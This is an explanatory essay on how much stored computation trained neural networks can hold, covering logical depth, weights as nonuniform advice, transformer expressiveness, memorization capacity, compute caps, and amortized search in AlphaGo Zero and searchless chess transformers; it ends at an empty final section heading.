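Logical depth can register stored work only in a long collection of answers, not in a single answer. No legal chess position has more than 218 possible moves, so eight bits are enough to specify a move. A program that prints those eight bits is short and fast, so every individual move is shallow at any useful significance level, however much analysis went into finding it.

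### A short number that contains a lot of work

The length of a store is a poor measure of the work that went into it. The 24-byte string that helps distinguish AES from random data would take about 2^317 hash computations to find. The halting problem is an even more extreme example.

There are 2^(n+1) − 1 bit strings of length at most n, so the number of halting programs among them fits into n + 1 bits. That number is enough to determine which of the programs halt. We run all of them in parallel, one step at a time, and count the ones that stop. Once the count reaches the stored number, all the others will run forever.

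The drawback is the waiting time, which is the longest running time of any halting program of up to n bits. It grows faster than any computable function.

Small Turing machines make this concrete. There are 21^10, or about 1.7 × 10^13, machines with five states and two symbols. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that, starting from a blank tape, the longest-running machine that eventually halts takes 47,176,870 steps. Three different stores can now settle whether any of these machines halts:

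| Store | Size | Work to answer one question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for every machine | 2.1 terabytes | One lookup |
| Longest running time | 26 bits | Up to 47,176,870 steps |
| Number of halting machines | 44 bits | Up to about 8 × 10^20 steps |

The count takes more space to store than the longest running time and is much slower to use. With six states, the count still fits in 56 bits, but using it would take more steps than a tower of fifteen tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on).

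The halting count has low logical depth for large n because it is almost incompressible. Suppose a program much shorter than n bits could print the count. With a few extra lines, that program could wait for all the halting programs to finish and then print a string that none of them had printed. But the extended program would still have fewer than n bits, so it would be one of those halting programs, which is a contradiction. Any program that prints the count must therefore contain nearly all of it, and a program that stores the count can print it quickly.

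The complete table of answers, by contrast, is deep. This fits the slow growth law, since computing the table from the halting count takes an enormous amount of time. The count is therefore practically useless under a runtime cap. Depth thus measures the stored work that a fast process can use.

### Problems with depth, and some alternatives

No program can compute logical depth. We can show that a program is compressible by finding a shorter one that prints it, but in general we can't prove that no shorter one exists. Finzi and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that in any given formal system, we can prove lower bounds on the Kolmogorov complexity of specific strings only up to some constant, typically no more than a few thousand bits. The depth assigned to the chess tables also depends on the unproved assumption that nobody will find a much faster way to compute them.

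The choice of significance level can greatly change a string's depth. Suppose a very short program generates a thousand bits of hard results. The string may be extremely deep at level 100, but it is shallow at a level somewhat above 1,000, because a program that contains the thousand bits now qualifies. The definition does not determine which level is right.

In 2006 Luis Antunes, Lance Fortnow and colleagues proposed a measure that does without the significance level. For a time limit t, they compare the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, K^t(x), with the Kolmogorov complexity K(x), which sets no time limit:

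> computational depth of x = K^t(x) − K(x)

This measure is the number of extra bits a program needs to be fast. It is close to zero for a string of zeros, a random string and the halting count. For the chess tables, it is close to their full size if the time limit is well below 10^19 steps but long enough to print them, unless there is a faster way to compute them. Someone still has to choose the time limit, but a runtime cap or a budget for the offline phase would provide one. The measure is also uncomputable, because K(x) is.

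Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity, a measure for observers with limited computing power. It describes a source of data, X, rather than a single string. The definition compares all programs that can calculate the probability of any possible dataset within T steps. Each program is scored by its length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities. The epiplexity of X is the length of the program with the smallest total. The rest of that total measures what looks random to an observer limited to T steps.

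An observer with very little time cannot run the short program that generates the chess tables, so a longer program that captures regularities in them may give a smaller total. An observer with more than enough time to run the generating program needs only the rules of chess, so the epiplexity is almost zero. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity for any polynomial-time observer, even though a short program produced it. By this measure, encrypting the chess tables with a secret key would hide nearly all the work in them from anyone without the key.

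Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler method plots a network's prediction error during training and measures the area between the curve and its final level. The other method trains a second network on data generated by the first and adds up the differences between their predictions. This method is more rigorous but harder to carry out, and the two methods mostly rank datasets in a similar order. Assuming that secure one-way functions exist, they also prove that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, but this guaranteed growth is far slower than the growth they see in some natural data.

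*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) applies the term to an agent's memory instead of a dataset. Its main definition is the mutual information between the agent's internal state and the hidden structure of its environment, or how many bits of information the state provides about that structure. This definition measures stored facts rather than stored computation. An agent cannot increase this quantity by calculating from what it already knows, so an agent that knows the rules of chess scores no higher after working out every seven-piece endgame. When the hidden structure is unknown, the paper uses the version based on program length and limited computation, which can register that work.

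## Trained weights as advice

For decades, advice mattered mainly in proofs because nearly all programs people use are uniform. Neural networks led Lance Fortnow to reconsider the role of advice. *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (Computational Complexity, 2025) describes training as a long offline computation that produces the weights, which turn a network into a nonuniform circuit. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) gives three reasons to regard weights as advice, based on running time, data and capabilities.

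A model answers within seconds or minutes, but training takes months and covers hundreds of trillions of tokens, so nobody could repeat it for each question. Each training token takes about as much computation as three forward passes, one to make a prediction and roughly two to work out how to adjust the weights. Training on 100 trillion tokens therefore takes about as many operations as writing 30 billion answers of 10,000 tokens each.

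The weights also depend on the training data, which they compress with some loss. Like advice, they contain information that a short general program could not supply.

Fortnow's point about capabilities is harder to state mathematically. As developers train on more data, models reason better and make fewer things up, so the new weights amount to a different and better algorithm. This point matters most for a runtime cap, because replacing a network's weights with better ones makes it more capable without adding operations per token.

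Fortnow also compares the number of weights with the length of the input. The latest models have about a trillion weights and a context window of about a million tokens. A trillion is the square of a million, and Fortnow puts the number of weights between the square and the cube of the input length, which is the kind of size P/poly allows for advice.

### Networks with infinitely precise weights

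*Computational Power of Neural Networks* (Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann, 1997) proves a correspondence between weights and advice for recurrent networks. Neurons in these networks feed their outputs back into one another, so a network with a fixed number of neurons can run for any number of steps. At each step, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and clips the result to lie between 0 and 1. The weights may be real numbers with infinitely many digits.

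Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag had already shown that the problems such networks can solve in polynomial time are exactly those in P/poly. A single weight can hold all the advice strings in its digits, and the network extracts them one by one. Conversely, an error in a weight grows by at most a constant factor per step, so the result depends only on a number of leading digits proportional to the running time. An ordinary program can therefore simulate the network if it receives these polynomially many digits as advice.

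Balcázar and colleagues show that what matters is how much information the digits contain:

| Weights | Problems the networks solve in polynomial time |
|---|---|
| Integers | Those that need only a fixed, finite memory |
| Rational numbers | P |
| Real numbers whose first n digits a fast program can rebuild from about log n bits | P/log, with advice of about log n bits |
| Real numbers that some program can compute | All decidable problems in P/poly |
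| Any real numbers | P/poly |

They also prove a hierarchy theorem: a large enough increase in the information that weights may contain always lets the networks solve more problems.

Real models store each weight in a small number of bits, often 16, so they have to spread information over many weights. *Deep Neural Networks* (He and Papakonstantinou, 2022) shows why a fair measure of a network's size has to count both the weights and the bits in each one. With weights of unlimited precision, about 2^(n/2) neurons are enough to compute any yes-or-no function of n bits, far fewer than the 2^n/n gates that most functions need in an ordinary circuit. For n = 20, on the order of a thousand neurons are enough, because the table of answers can be cut into 1,024 pieces and each piece stored in one weight as a 1,024-bit number. The saving disappears once the network's size includes the bits in its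 weights.

### How far the analogy holds

Advice may change with the input length, but a deployed model has one set of weights for every input up to its maximum length. This difference disappears if the advice for length n must also work for all shorter inputs, as Balcázar and colleagues require.

The fixed maximum input length is a bigger problem. P/poly describes how advice grows with input length, and a single pair of numbers can't show growth. At an input length n of a million, an advice length of a trillion equals n², which is polynomial, but it is also about 2^(n/25,000), which is exponential. Every function with a bounded input length belongs to P/poly anyway, so calling a model's weights "polynomial advice" proves nothing about what the model can do. We can still compare the actual quantities. The offline work exceeds the work on one answer by a factor of billions, and the weights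 hold far too little data to list an answer for every possible input.

Training is also a uniform process, as Fortnow acknowledges. The training program is short and must finish in a feasible time. A theorem by He and Papakonstantinou shows that if a polynomial-time program prints the network for each input length, the networks solve exactly the problems in P. Balcázar and colleagues show that networks with computable weights cannot solve undecidable problems. A training program with no outside data therefore cannot produce the more powerful kinds of advice, such as advice that would let a network solve an undecidable problem.

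A polynomial-time program could redo polynomial offline work, but a model with capped runtime computation can't retrain itself for months before it answers. Real training programs also receive outside data, including proofs, programs and calculations that people and other machines have already produced, so the offline work behind the weights is larger than the training run.

Good advice can also exist without any feasible way to learn it. Fortnow's example is a dataset that pairs each input x with its encryption under one fixed secret key, using a cipher such as AES. A network whose weights contained the key could recover x from the encryption every time. But an efficient training process that found such weights would break the cipher.

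Fortnow's main theorem describes a case in which no weights would help. Suppose the training data come from a secure pseudorandom generator with a fresh random seed for each string. Any polynomial-size model that predicts these strings at least as well as random guessing must be almost indistinguishable from random guessing. The theorem covers every set of weights of that size, so it holds no matter how much compute is used in training.

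The third difficulty is that weights contain facts as well as computation. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that states the value of 2^100. A model that later gives the right number may have memorized it or learned to multiply. The paper separates what a model retains about particular training examples from what it has learned about the process that generates such examples.

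The distinction between particular examples and general patterns does not quite match the distinction between facts and computation. A memorized proof is a particular example, but it stores the result of a long search. The rule that French adjectives usually follow their nouns is a general pattern, but it could not have been calculated without observing French speakers. Because weights can hold both facts and the results of computation, their size gives an upper limit on the stored computation but not an estimate of it.

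### What one forward pass can do

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every token position gathers information from other positions and then processes it. A layer can process all positions at the same time, but it needs the output of the layer before it.

Theorists compare a transformer's forward pass with TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve. Their gates can have any number of inputs and include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states the standard result that a TC⁰ circuit family can compute one forward pass if the number of layers is constant, the context length is polynomial in the input length n, and numbers have about log n bits of precision. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows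 that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with n.

Suppose five cups stand in a row and are rearranged by a list of n swaps. Theorists believe that working out where every cup ends up lies outside TC⁰, because each swap acts on the result of the previous ones. A model that is allowed to write can use its output as memory by recording the order of the cups after each swap. Each new line then requires only one simple update of the line before.

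The same method works for any computation. A very shallow circuit can compute the next state of a Turing machine from the current one, so a model can run the machine by writing down one state after another. Fortnow relies on this to treat models with only about a hundred layers as capable of polynomial-time computation. A model can also write a program and have a computer run it, so the computation happens outside the network.

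How much the written steps add to a transformer's computational power depends on their number, t. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that each step works like an additional TC⁰ circuit that can use the results of earlier ones. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that about n steps, where n is the input length, are enough for every function computable in linear time. Conversely, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a Turing machine can simulate a transformer writing t steps in about n² + t² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Transformers with polynomially many written steps can therefore compute exactly what is computable in polynomial time, provided the weights follow one uniform rule. If the weights may change arbitrarily with the input length, even two layers are enough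 for all of P/poly, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025).

The 2023 paper left open whether about log n steps of writing could take transformers beyond TC⁰, and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that they can't. There are only polynomially many possible texts of that length, so a circuit can check all of them in parallel, pick the one the model would have written, and return the model's answer.

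A model without written reasoning may still be able to solve the cup problem, because TC⁰, like P/poly, describes how resources grow with input length, while a real network has a particular number of layers. The network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 20 rounds for a million swaps, so a network with a hundred layers could spend five layers on each round. That is enough depth for every list of swaps that fits into its context, if training can find suitable weights.

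A limit on depth rules out only problems with no shortcut, and proving that a problem has none is extremely difficult. In October 2025, the blog Computational Complexity pointed out that nobody could even prove that some problem in NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, is beyond nonuniform TC⁰ circuits. Fortnow would find it incredibly surprising if such circuits could solve every problem in NEXP, but nobody has proved how much a better set of weights could achieve in one pass.

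### Answers without written reasoning

Forbidding a model to write anything before its answer is about the strictest cap possible on serial computation. The number of layers then sets the limit, and it has changed little while training has grown. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, discusses rumours about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses a "looped" design that runs the same layers more than once per token. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese report *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is still within a factor of two of that in GPT-4 (2023).

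*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* tests how much a model can do under this restriction. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition math problems when it had to answer immediately. When it was given meaningless text before answering, such as "Filler: 1 2 3 …", its score rose to 51%. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10^−7).

The filler gives the layers more token positions at which to work in parallel, but it contains no hints and the model can't use it to write down intermediate results. In theory this is another way to widen the network, and it keeps a transformer of fixed depth within TC⁰. Earlier studies found that models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler, whereas many recent ones improve substantially. Newer weights therefore use parallel computation that was also available to the older models. A cap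 on FLOP would include this extra work, which a cap on written reasoning alone would miss.

The 45% result comes from one model, so it can't show how quickly unaided performance is rising. Some of the problems, or similar ones, may also have been in the training data. This would not be a flaw in the test when assessing a runtime cap, because a remembered solution is also stored work.

Written reasoning may also be getting shorter because the weights are better. According to 华尔街见闻, Raschka thinks stronger models need less written reasoning because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, for example, Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance.

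### How much the weights can hold

To measure the storage capacity of a network, researchers train it on random data, which has no patterns to learn. Morris and colleagues used sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million weights on larger and larger sets of sequences and calculated how many bits shorter a description of the data became with the trained model. The models memorized small sets completely, but the amount memorized stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 sequences.

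Storing each weight as a 32-bit number instead of a 16-bit one raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

Other experiments give somewhat lower figures. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) trained a small two-layer transformer to map pairs of numbers to a random third number and measured 2.9 bits per weight. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used invented biographies and found about 2 bits per weight if each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but only 1 bit if it appeared 100 times.

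At 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights could store 250 to 450 gigabytes, about 2% of the size of the seven-piece chess tables. This is an extrapolation, since Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models at least 50,000 times smaller. A training set of 100 trillion tokens, at three to four bytes per token, is nearly a thousand times larger than the model's capacity. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models began to learn general patterns once the data exceeded their capacity. A model of limited size, like the pamphlet for adding numbers, does better to store a method than a long list of cases.

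Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that these estimates are too low because earlier researchers trained too briefly and did not tune their settings well enough. They created random facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France" and looked for the smallest transformer that could learn all of them, showing it each fact up to 40,000 times. Over 11 datasets with 45 to 49,920 facts, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so capacity grew exponentially with width.

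The network seems small for the number of facts it stores because the count of weights leaves out the embedding table, which has one row of weights for every person, place or relation. In these experiments, the number of rows grew in proportion to the number of facts, N. Each row has on the order of log N weights, so the table has on the order of N log N. Naming one of the possible answers takes about log N bits, so N facts also contain on the order of N log N bits. With the table included, the number of bits per weight stays roughly constant as N grows.

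Basareh and colleagues also cite a theorem by Tokio Kajitsuka and Issei Sato that about √N weights are enough to memorize N facts. Those weights must be very precise. N arbitrary yes-or-no facts contain N bits, so √N weights have to hold an average of √N bits each. For a billion facts, that means about 32,000 weights of 32,000 bits each. Better training may well raise the measured capacity, but a 16-bit weight can't hold more than 16 bits, so a trillion of them can't hold more than 2 terabytes.

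### When a cap on operations limits the store

A dense network uses all its weights for every token. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per weight, plus some work that depends on the length of the context. If a cap allows C FLOP per answer and the model processes k tokens, including the question, the number of weights can be at most

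> C / 2k

With a cap of 10^15 FLOP and 1,000 tokens, a dense network can have at most 500 billion weights, which hold roughly 125 to 225 gigabytes. With only 10 tokens, it could have 50 trillion weights and hold 12.5 to 22.5 terabytes, about as much as the chess tables. The cap thus acts like a limit on circuit size, and a network that stores more can run fewer steps. A limit on tokens alone would not restrict how much the network can store.

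Looped designs make the cap on weights stricter. A network that runs every layer twice per token can have only half as many weights for the same number of operations.

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few experts for each token. The rest stay in memory, unused for that token. Designers can therefore add experts with little change in the number of operations per token, just as a table in random-access memory can grow with little change in the work per lookup.

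OpenAI's two gpt-oss models show how far apart the two numbers can be. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compares them. The last two rows of this table follow from the weight counts, at 2 FLOP per active weight and 2 to 3.6 bits per stored weight:

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 21 billion | 117 billion | 5.6 |
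| Active weights per token | 3.6 billion | 5.1 billion | 1.4 |
| Share of weights active | 17% | 4.4% | |
| Operations per token | 7.2 billion FLOP | 10.2 billion FLOP | 1.4 |
| Estimated store | 5–9 gigabytes | 29–53 gigabytes | 5.6 |

A cap that allows 40% more operations per token thus lets a model store more than five times as much. The estimate assumes that experts store as much per weight as the transformers in the capacity experiments.

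The larger model scored higher than the smaller one at every token budget that Ruiloba Portilla examined. Each of its tokens takes 1.4 times as many operations, so a budget in tokens favours it slightly. We also can't attribute the whole difference to its larger store of weights, because OpenAI used nine times as much compute to train it. If training compute is proportional to active weights times training tokens, the larger model processed about six times as many tokens in training. From the smaller model to the larger, training compute and the store of weights both grew much more than the computation per token.

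The cap limits how much of the store the model can use in a single answer. At 5.1 billion weights per token, gpt-oss-120b needs at least 23 tokens to use all its weights once. A network with a thousand times as many experts would need at least 23,000, so a short answer could use only a small part of its weights. But different questions could use different parts, so a cap on each answer doesn't limit how much of the store the model can use across all its answers.

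A retrieval system keeps stored knowledge outside the network, in a collection of documents or a database. It searches the collection and adds what it finds to the model's input. An index keeps the search short even when the collection is huge, and the model processes only the text it receives. A small model with access to the seven-piece chess tables could play those endgames perfectly, even though its weights could hold only a tiny fraction of the tables.

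## Learned policies that replace search

A program can choose a move by searching for a good one when its turn comes or by applying a function it learned from earlier positions. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge calls the first approach direct optimization and the second amortized optimization. A runtime cap mainly restricts search, so its effect depends on how well learned functions can replace search.

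Let x be a question, y a possible answer, and L(y; x) a loss, a number that is smaller the better y answers x. Direct optimization works out

> y*(x) = argmin_y L(y; x)

This is the y with the smallest loss, and the search for it starts afresh for every x. Amortized optimization uses a function f_φ, typically a neural network with weights φ. The offline phase collects pairs of questions and good answers and chooses the weights

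> φ* = argmin_φ E[ℓ(y, f_φ(x))]

Here E is the average over the collected pairs (x, y), and ℓ measures how far the function's output is from the known answer. For a new question x, the online phase only computes f_φ*(x).

Millidge's own formulas use θ for both the answer and the result of training, although training chooses φ. A reader pointed this out in the comments and proposed a version close to the one above. The reader's loss for direct optimization did not include x, but the loss must depend on the question, or every question would have the same best answer.

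### Amortized inference

The term comes from statistics. Suppose a statistician has some data, such as an image, and wants to know how probable each of its possible hidden causes is. These probabilities form the posterior distribution, which is usually too hard to compute exactly. Variational inference picks the closest match from a family of simpler distributions by solving an optimization problem for every image. Amortized inference trains a network to predict the solution.

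*Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) defines amortized inference broadly, as using earlier solutions "or other pre-computation" to solve later problems faster, and notes evidence that people do this. *Amortized Variational Inference* (2022) links the idea to Donald Michie's 1968 work on memoizing, in which a program keeps the answers it has computed. A network is more flexible than a list of old answers because it also responds to questions that are not on the list.

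The same reader also questioned why Millidge's formula for direct inference measures the distance to the joint distribution of causes and data instead of the posterior. For fixed data x, the two distributions differ only by a constant factor, so the same approximation minimizes the distance to either.

A trained network can save a great deal of time. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives the example of a model of handwritten digits. A trained network handled a batch of 1,024 inference problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

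Using one learned function can give worse answers than optimizing separately for each question, a loss statisticians call the amortization gap. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) reports that this gap accounts for most of the error in such models. One remedy, which Amos calls semi-amortized, is to let the network make a first guess and then improve it with a few steps of direct optimization. In the simulated control tasks of *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (2020), a network that answered in one step came close to the best action but sometimes missed it, while a network that repeatedly refined its answer found it.

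### When precomputation pays

Suppose direct optimization takes D operations per question, the trained function takes A, and training takes P. Answering Q questions then takes QD operations by direct optimization and P + QA with the trained function. Training saves work overall when

> Q > P / (D − A)

With P = 10^24, D = 10^18 and A = 10^12, the break-even point is about a million questions. A service with a million users reaches it once each user has asked one question. Making the trained function faster would hardly change this, since D − A is already almost equal to D. If the function saved only half of D, the break-even point would be two million questions.

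The offline phase often gets its training examples by solving M questions directly. P is then at least MD, so the system saves work only if Q, the number of new questions it answers, is larger than M.

The formula assumes that both methods give equally good answers, and it counts total work, which a runtime cap does not limit. In this example, a cap of 10^15 operations per answer would rule out direct optimization but allow the trained function. Someone who has to stay under the cap might therefore train the function even to answer a single important question.

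### How search trains a policy

AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) learned Go by playing against itself, beginning with random moves. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value).

During training, the program chose each move by running 1,600 simulations in a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of play. At every step it picks the move with the highest score, which is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, plus a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves the policy favours and shrinks as the program tries them more often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the program converts the number of visits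 to each move into a new set of probabilities.

The move choices that come from search are usually better than the network's first guess. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a network that initially ranks a pawn-winning move first. The search then finds a dangerous reply for the opponent and gives more of its visits to a safer move.

Training then adjusts the weights so that the policy predicts the visit counts and the value predicts the winner of the game. The next search starts with better guesses and spends less time on bad moves, so it produces better visit counts for the network to learn from. Each round stores some of the results of search in the weights.

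The searches have to be long enough to find something the network has not already learned. Braun points out that very short searches mostly reproduce the network's own choices, and that very long ones require too much computation per training example.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained the final version of AlphaGo Zero for about 40 days, on 29 million games. They compared it with its own network playing alone, which simply chose the most probable move, and with older versions of AlphaGo. Programs that searched had five seconds per move. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of the time:

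| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) with search | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) with search | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Fan, which ran on 176 graphics processors, had beaten the European champion. Two years later, a single pass through a better network was nearly as strong. But adding search to that network still raised its rating by 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, this difference means odds of about 200,000 to one in favour of the searching program, although nobody could measure such odds directly.

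Braun's much smaller chess program shows the same pattern. It learned from 3.25 million games against itself in two and a half days on eight graphics processors, using an estimated 100 billion simulations. Its network has 6.32 million weights, and its rating depends heavily on how many simulations it may run per move:

| Simulations per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
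| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

This program would lose about 800 points if it were capped at 100 simulations and about 1,600 if search were banned, so the first 100 simulations add about as much as all the rest.

### Chess without search

AlphaGo Zero's developers trained its network to guide a search, so its rating without search may understate what training can achieve. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained transformers to play chess without search. They took the positions from 10 million online games and had the engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move. The engine produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

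The largest transformer has 270 million weights in 16 layers. Given a position and a move, it predicts which of 128 equal ranges contains Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. To play, the program runs the transformer on every legal move and picks the move with the highest expected chance of winning. Memorization can't explain much of its success, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions in the test also occurred in the training data.

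Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament and gave the players 10,000 puzzles, in which a player had to find the whole sequence of correct moves:

| Player | Search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million weights | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
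| Leela Chess Zero, policy only | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value only | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

AlphaZero is the chess-playing successor of AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same method. Leela's value network, which evaluates only the positions one move ahead, came within 52 Elo points of AlphaZero running 400 simulations. The transformer was 412 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it, so it would score about 9% against that version.

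In fast online games against people, the transformer reached a rating of 2,895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site, it reached only 2,299. The researchers suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, programs punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid calling such networks "grandmaster" because nobody has tested them in slow games, where players have time to think.

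Two of the transformer's weaknesses arise because its input is only the current position. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the transformer has no record of which positions have already occurred, and no amount of training could supply one. It can also fail to finish a game it is winning easily. If several moves all have a predicted chance of winning of nearly 100%, it may start one winning plan, then switch to another on the next move. To address this, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish whenever the five best moves all scored above 99%, so their program relied on search in those positions.

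Playing without search does not necessarily take less computation. The transformer uses about 10^12 FLOP to choose a move if it processes each legal move separately, assuming 2 FLOP per weight per token, 79 tokens per move and about 30 legal moves. Stockfish runs for 1.5 seconds on one processor core, which is perhaps 5 billion clock cycles. Even at 30 operations per cycle, that is around a tenth of the transformer's total. A cap on operations could therefore rule out the transformer while still allowing the search it replaced.

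Later networks play better from a single pass. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a transformer designed for the chessboard. When used with search, it added over 100 Elo points to Leela. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of Leela's transformers, with 15 layers and no search, won all five games against a human rated above 2,100. But the best engines still search. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish had a rating of 3,652 in April 2026 and Leela 3,444, on a different scale from the earlier ratings.

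Miłosz and colleagues argue that copying a search is not the best way to learn to play without one. The visit counts show which moves were worth examining during a search, but a player that can't search needs to know which move to play. The training games also come from a stronger player, so they contain few of the positions that the network reaches in its own games. To correct both problems, they had a Leela network play itself with one pass per position and rewarded it for winning.

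About two thousand training steps raised the model's accuracy on puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on checkmates in four moves from 77% to 81%. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points in play. These gains are small compared with the hundreds of points that search adds, so the mismatch probably explains only a little of the gap, unless much longer training would help.

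### Unfamiliar questions

A search applies the rules to whatever position is on the board, whereas a learned function relies on similarity to its training data. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how well such a function handles unfamiliar positions. They trained a 270-million-weight transformer to predict Stockfish's preferred move and excluded from its training data all positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as boards with three white queens. Then they tested it on these positions and on variants of chess.

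The transformer had learned the rules well. It made legal moves in at least 96% of the unfamiliar positions, except on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, where the figure was 90%. It was less reliable at choosing good moves in unfamiliar positions, and on the knight boards it chose Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time.

In a tournament of ordinary chess against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the model came third out of six. It came fifth in Chess960, Fischer's variant with shuffled starting positions, and last in Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, although it still won 107 of its 500 Horde games. Against opponents on the site Lichess, many of them human, its Chess960 rating was as good as its ordinary one. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that it does relatively better at Chess960 there because people also rely on remembered patterns, while Stockfish searches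 in the same way from any starting position.

More capacity doesn't necessarily help a network handle new combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies networks that break data down into hidden components. It reports that enlarging the network made it almost perfect on combinations of components seen in training, but it remained completely wrong on a new combination.

*Model of Models* (2026) examines networks that take a few examples of a new task and produce a small specialized model for it. The method did well on tasks that a few examples can specify, such as fitting a wave, even when the researchers rescaled the waves beyond the training range. It solved none of the unseen puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning in which each puzzle follows its own rule. On kinds of function it had not learned, it gave confident wrong answers.

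Amos likewise expects a fully amortized model to work best when solutions are predictable and questions do not vary too widely. Solutions are least predictable when inverting a random function, because earlier ones give no information about the next. A network could only memorize them, so the bounds on stored tables would apply to its weights. Chess endgame tablebases avoid the problem of unfamiliar positions by listing every position.

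### Turning long reasoning into short answers

In language models, written reasoning can take the place of a tree search. A developer can have a model write several long solutions to each problem, discard those that fail a check, such as a comparison with the known answer or a test of the program, and then train the model to give the remaining answers directly or after a much shorter explanation. This is a form of distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the outputs of a slower system. The improved model can use the tokens it saves to attempt harder problems, and its successful solutions become the next round of training data.

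A commenter on Millidge's post gives a related example. One model can generate many answers to a question, and a second model, trained to predict human ratings, can select the best. A developer can instead use the same ratings to train the first model to produce a good answer on its first attempt. This training takes more work beforehand but avoids the repeated attempts later.

The break-even formula applies here too. Suppose a model makes eight attempts of 10,000 tokens at each of 100,000 problems, and the developer then trains it on one 500-token answer per problem. Training on a token takes about as much computation as generating three, so the offline work is equivalent to generating 81,500 tokens per problem. Each later question takes 500 tokens instead of 10,000, so the computation saved equals the offline computation after about 860,000 questions.

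Such training can't shorten every kind of reasoning. Tracking a long enough list of cup swaps, for example, probably has no shortcut that fits into a fixed number of layers. Distillation works where the model can learn a shortcut or recognize a familiar type of problem. It may be one reason recent models need less written reasoning, but other changes in training could also explain this.

### Work carried from one call to the next

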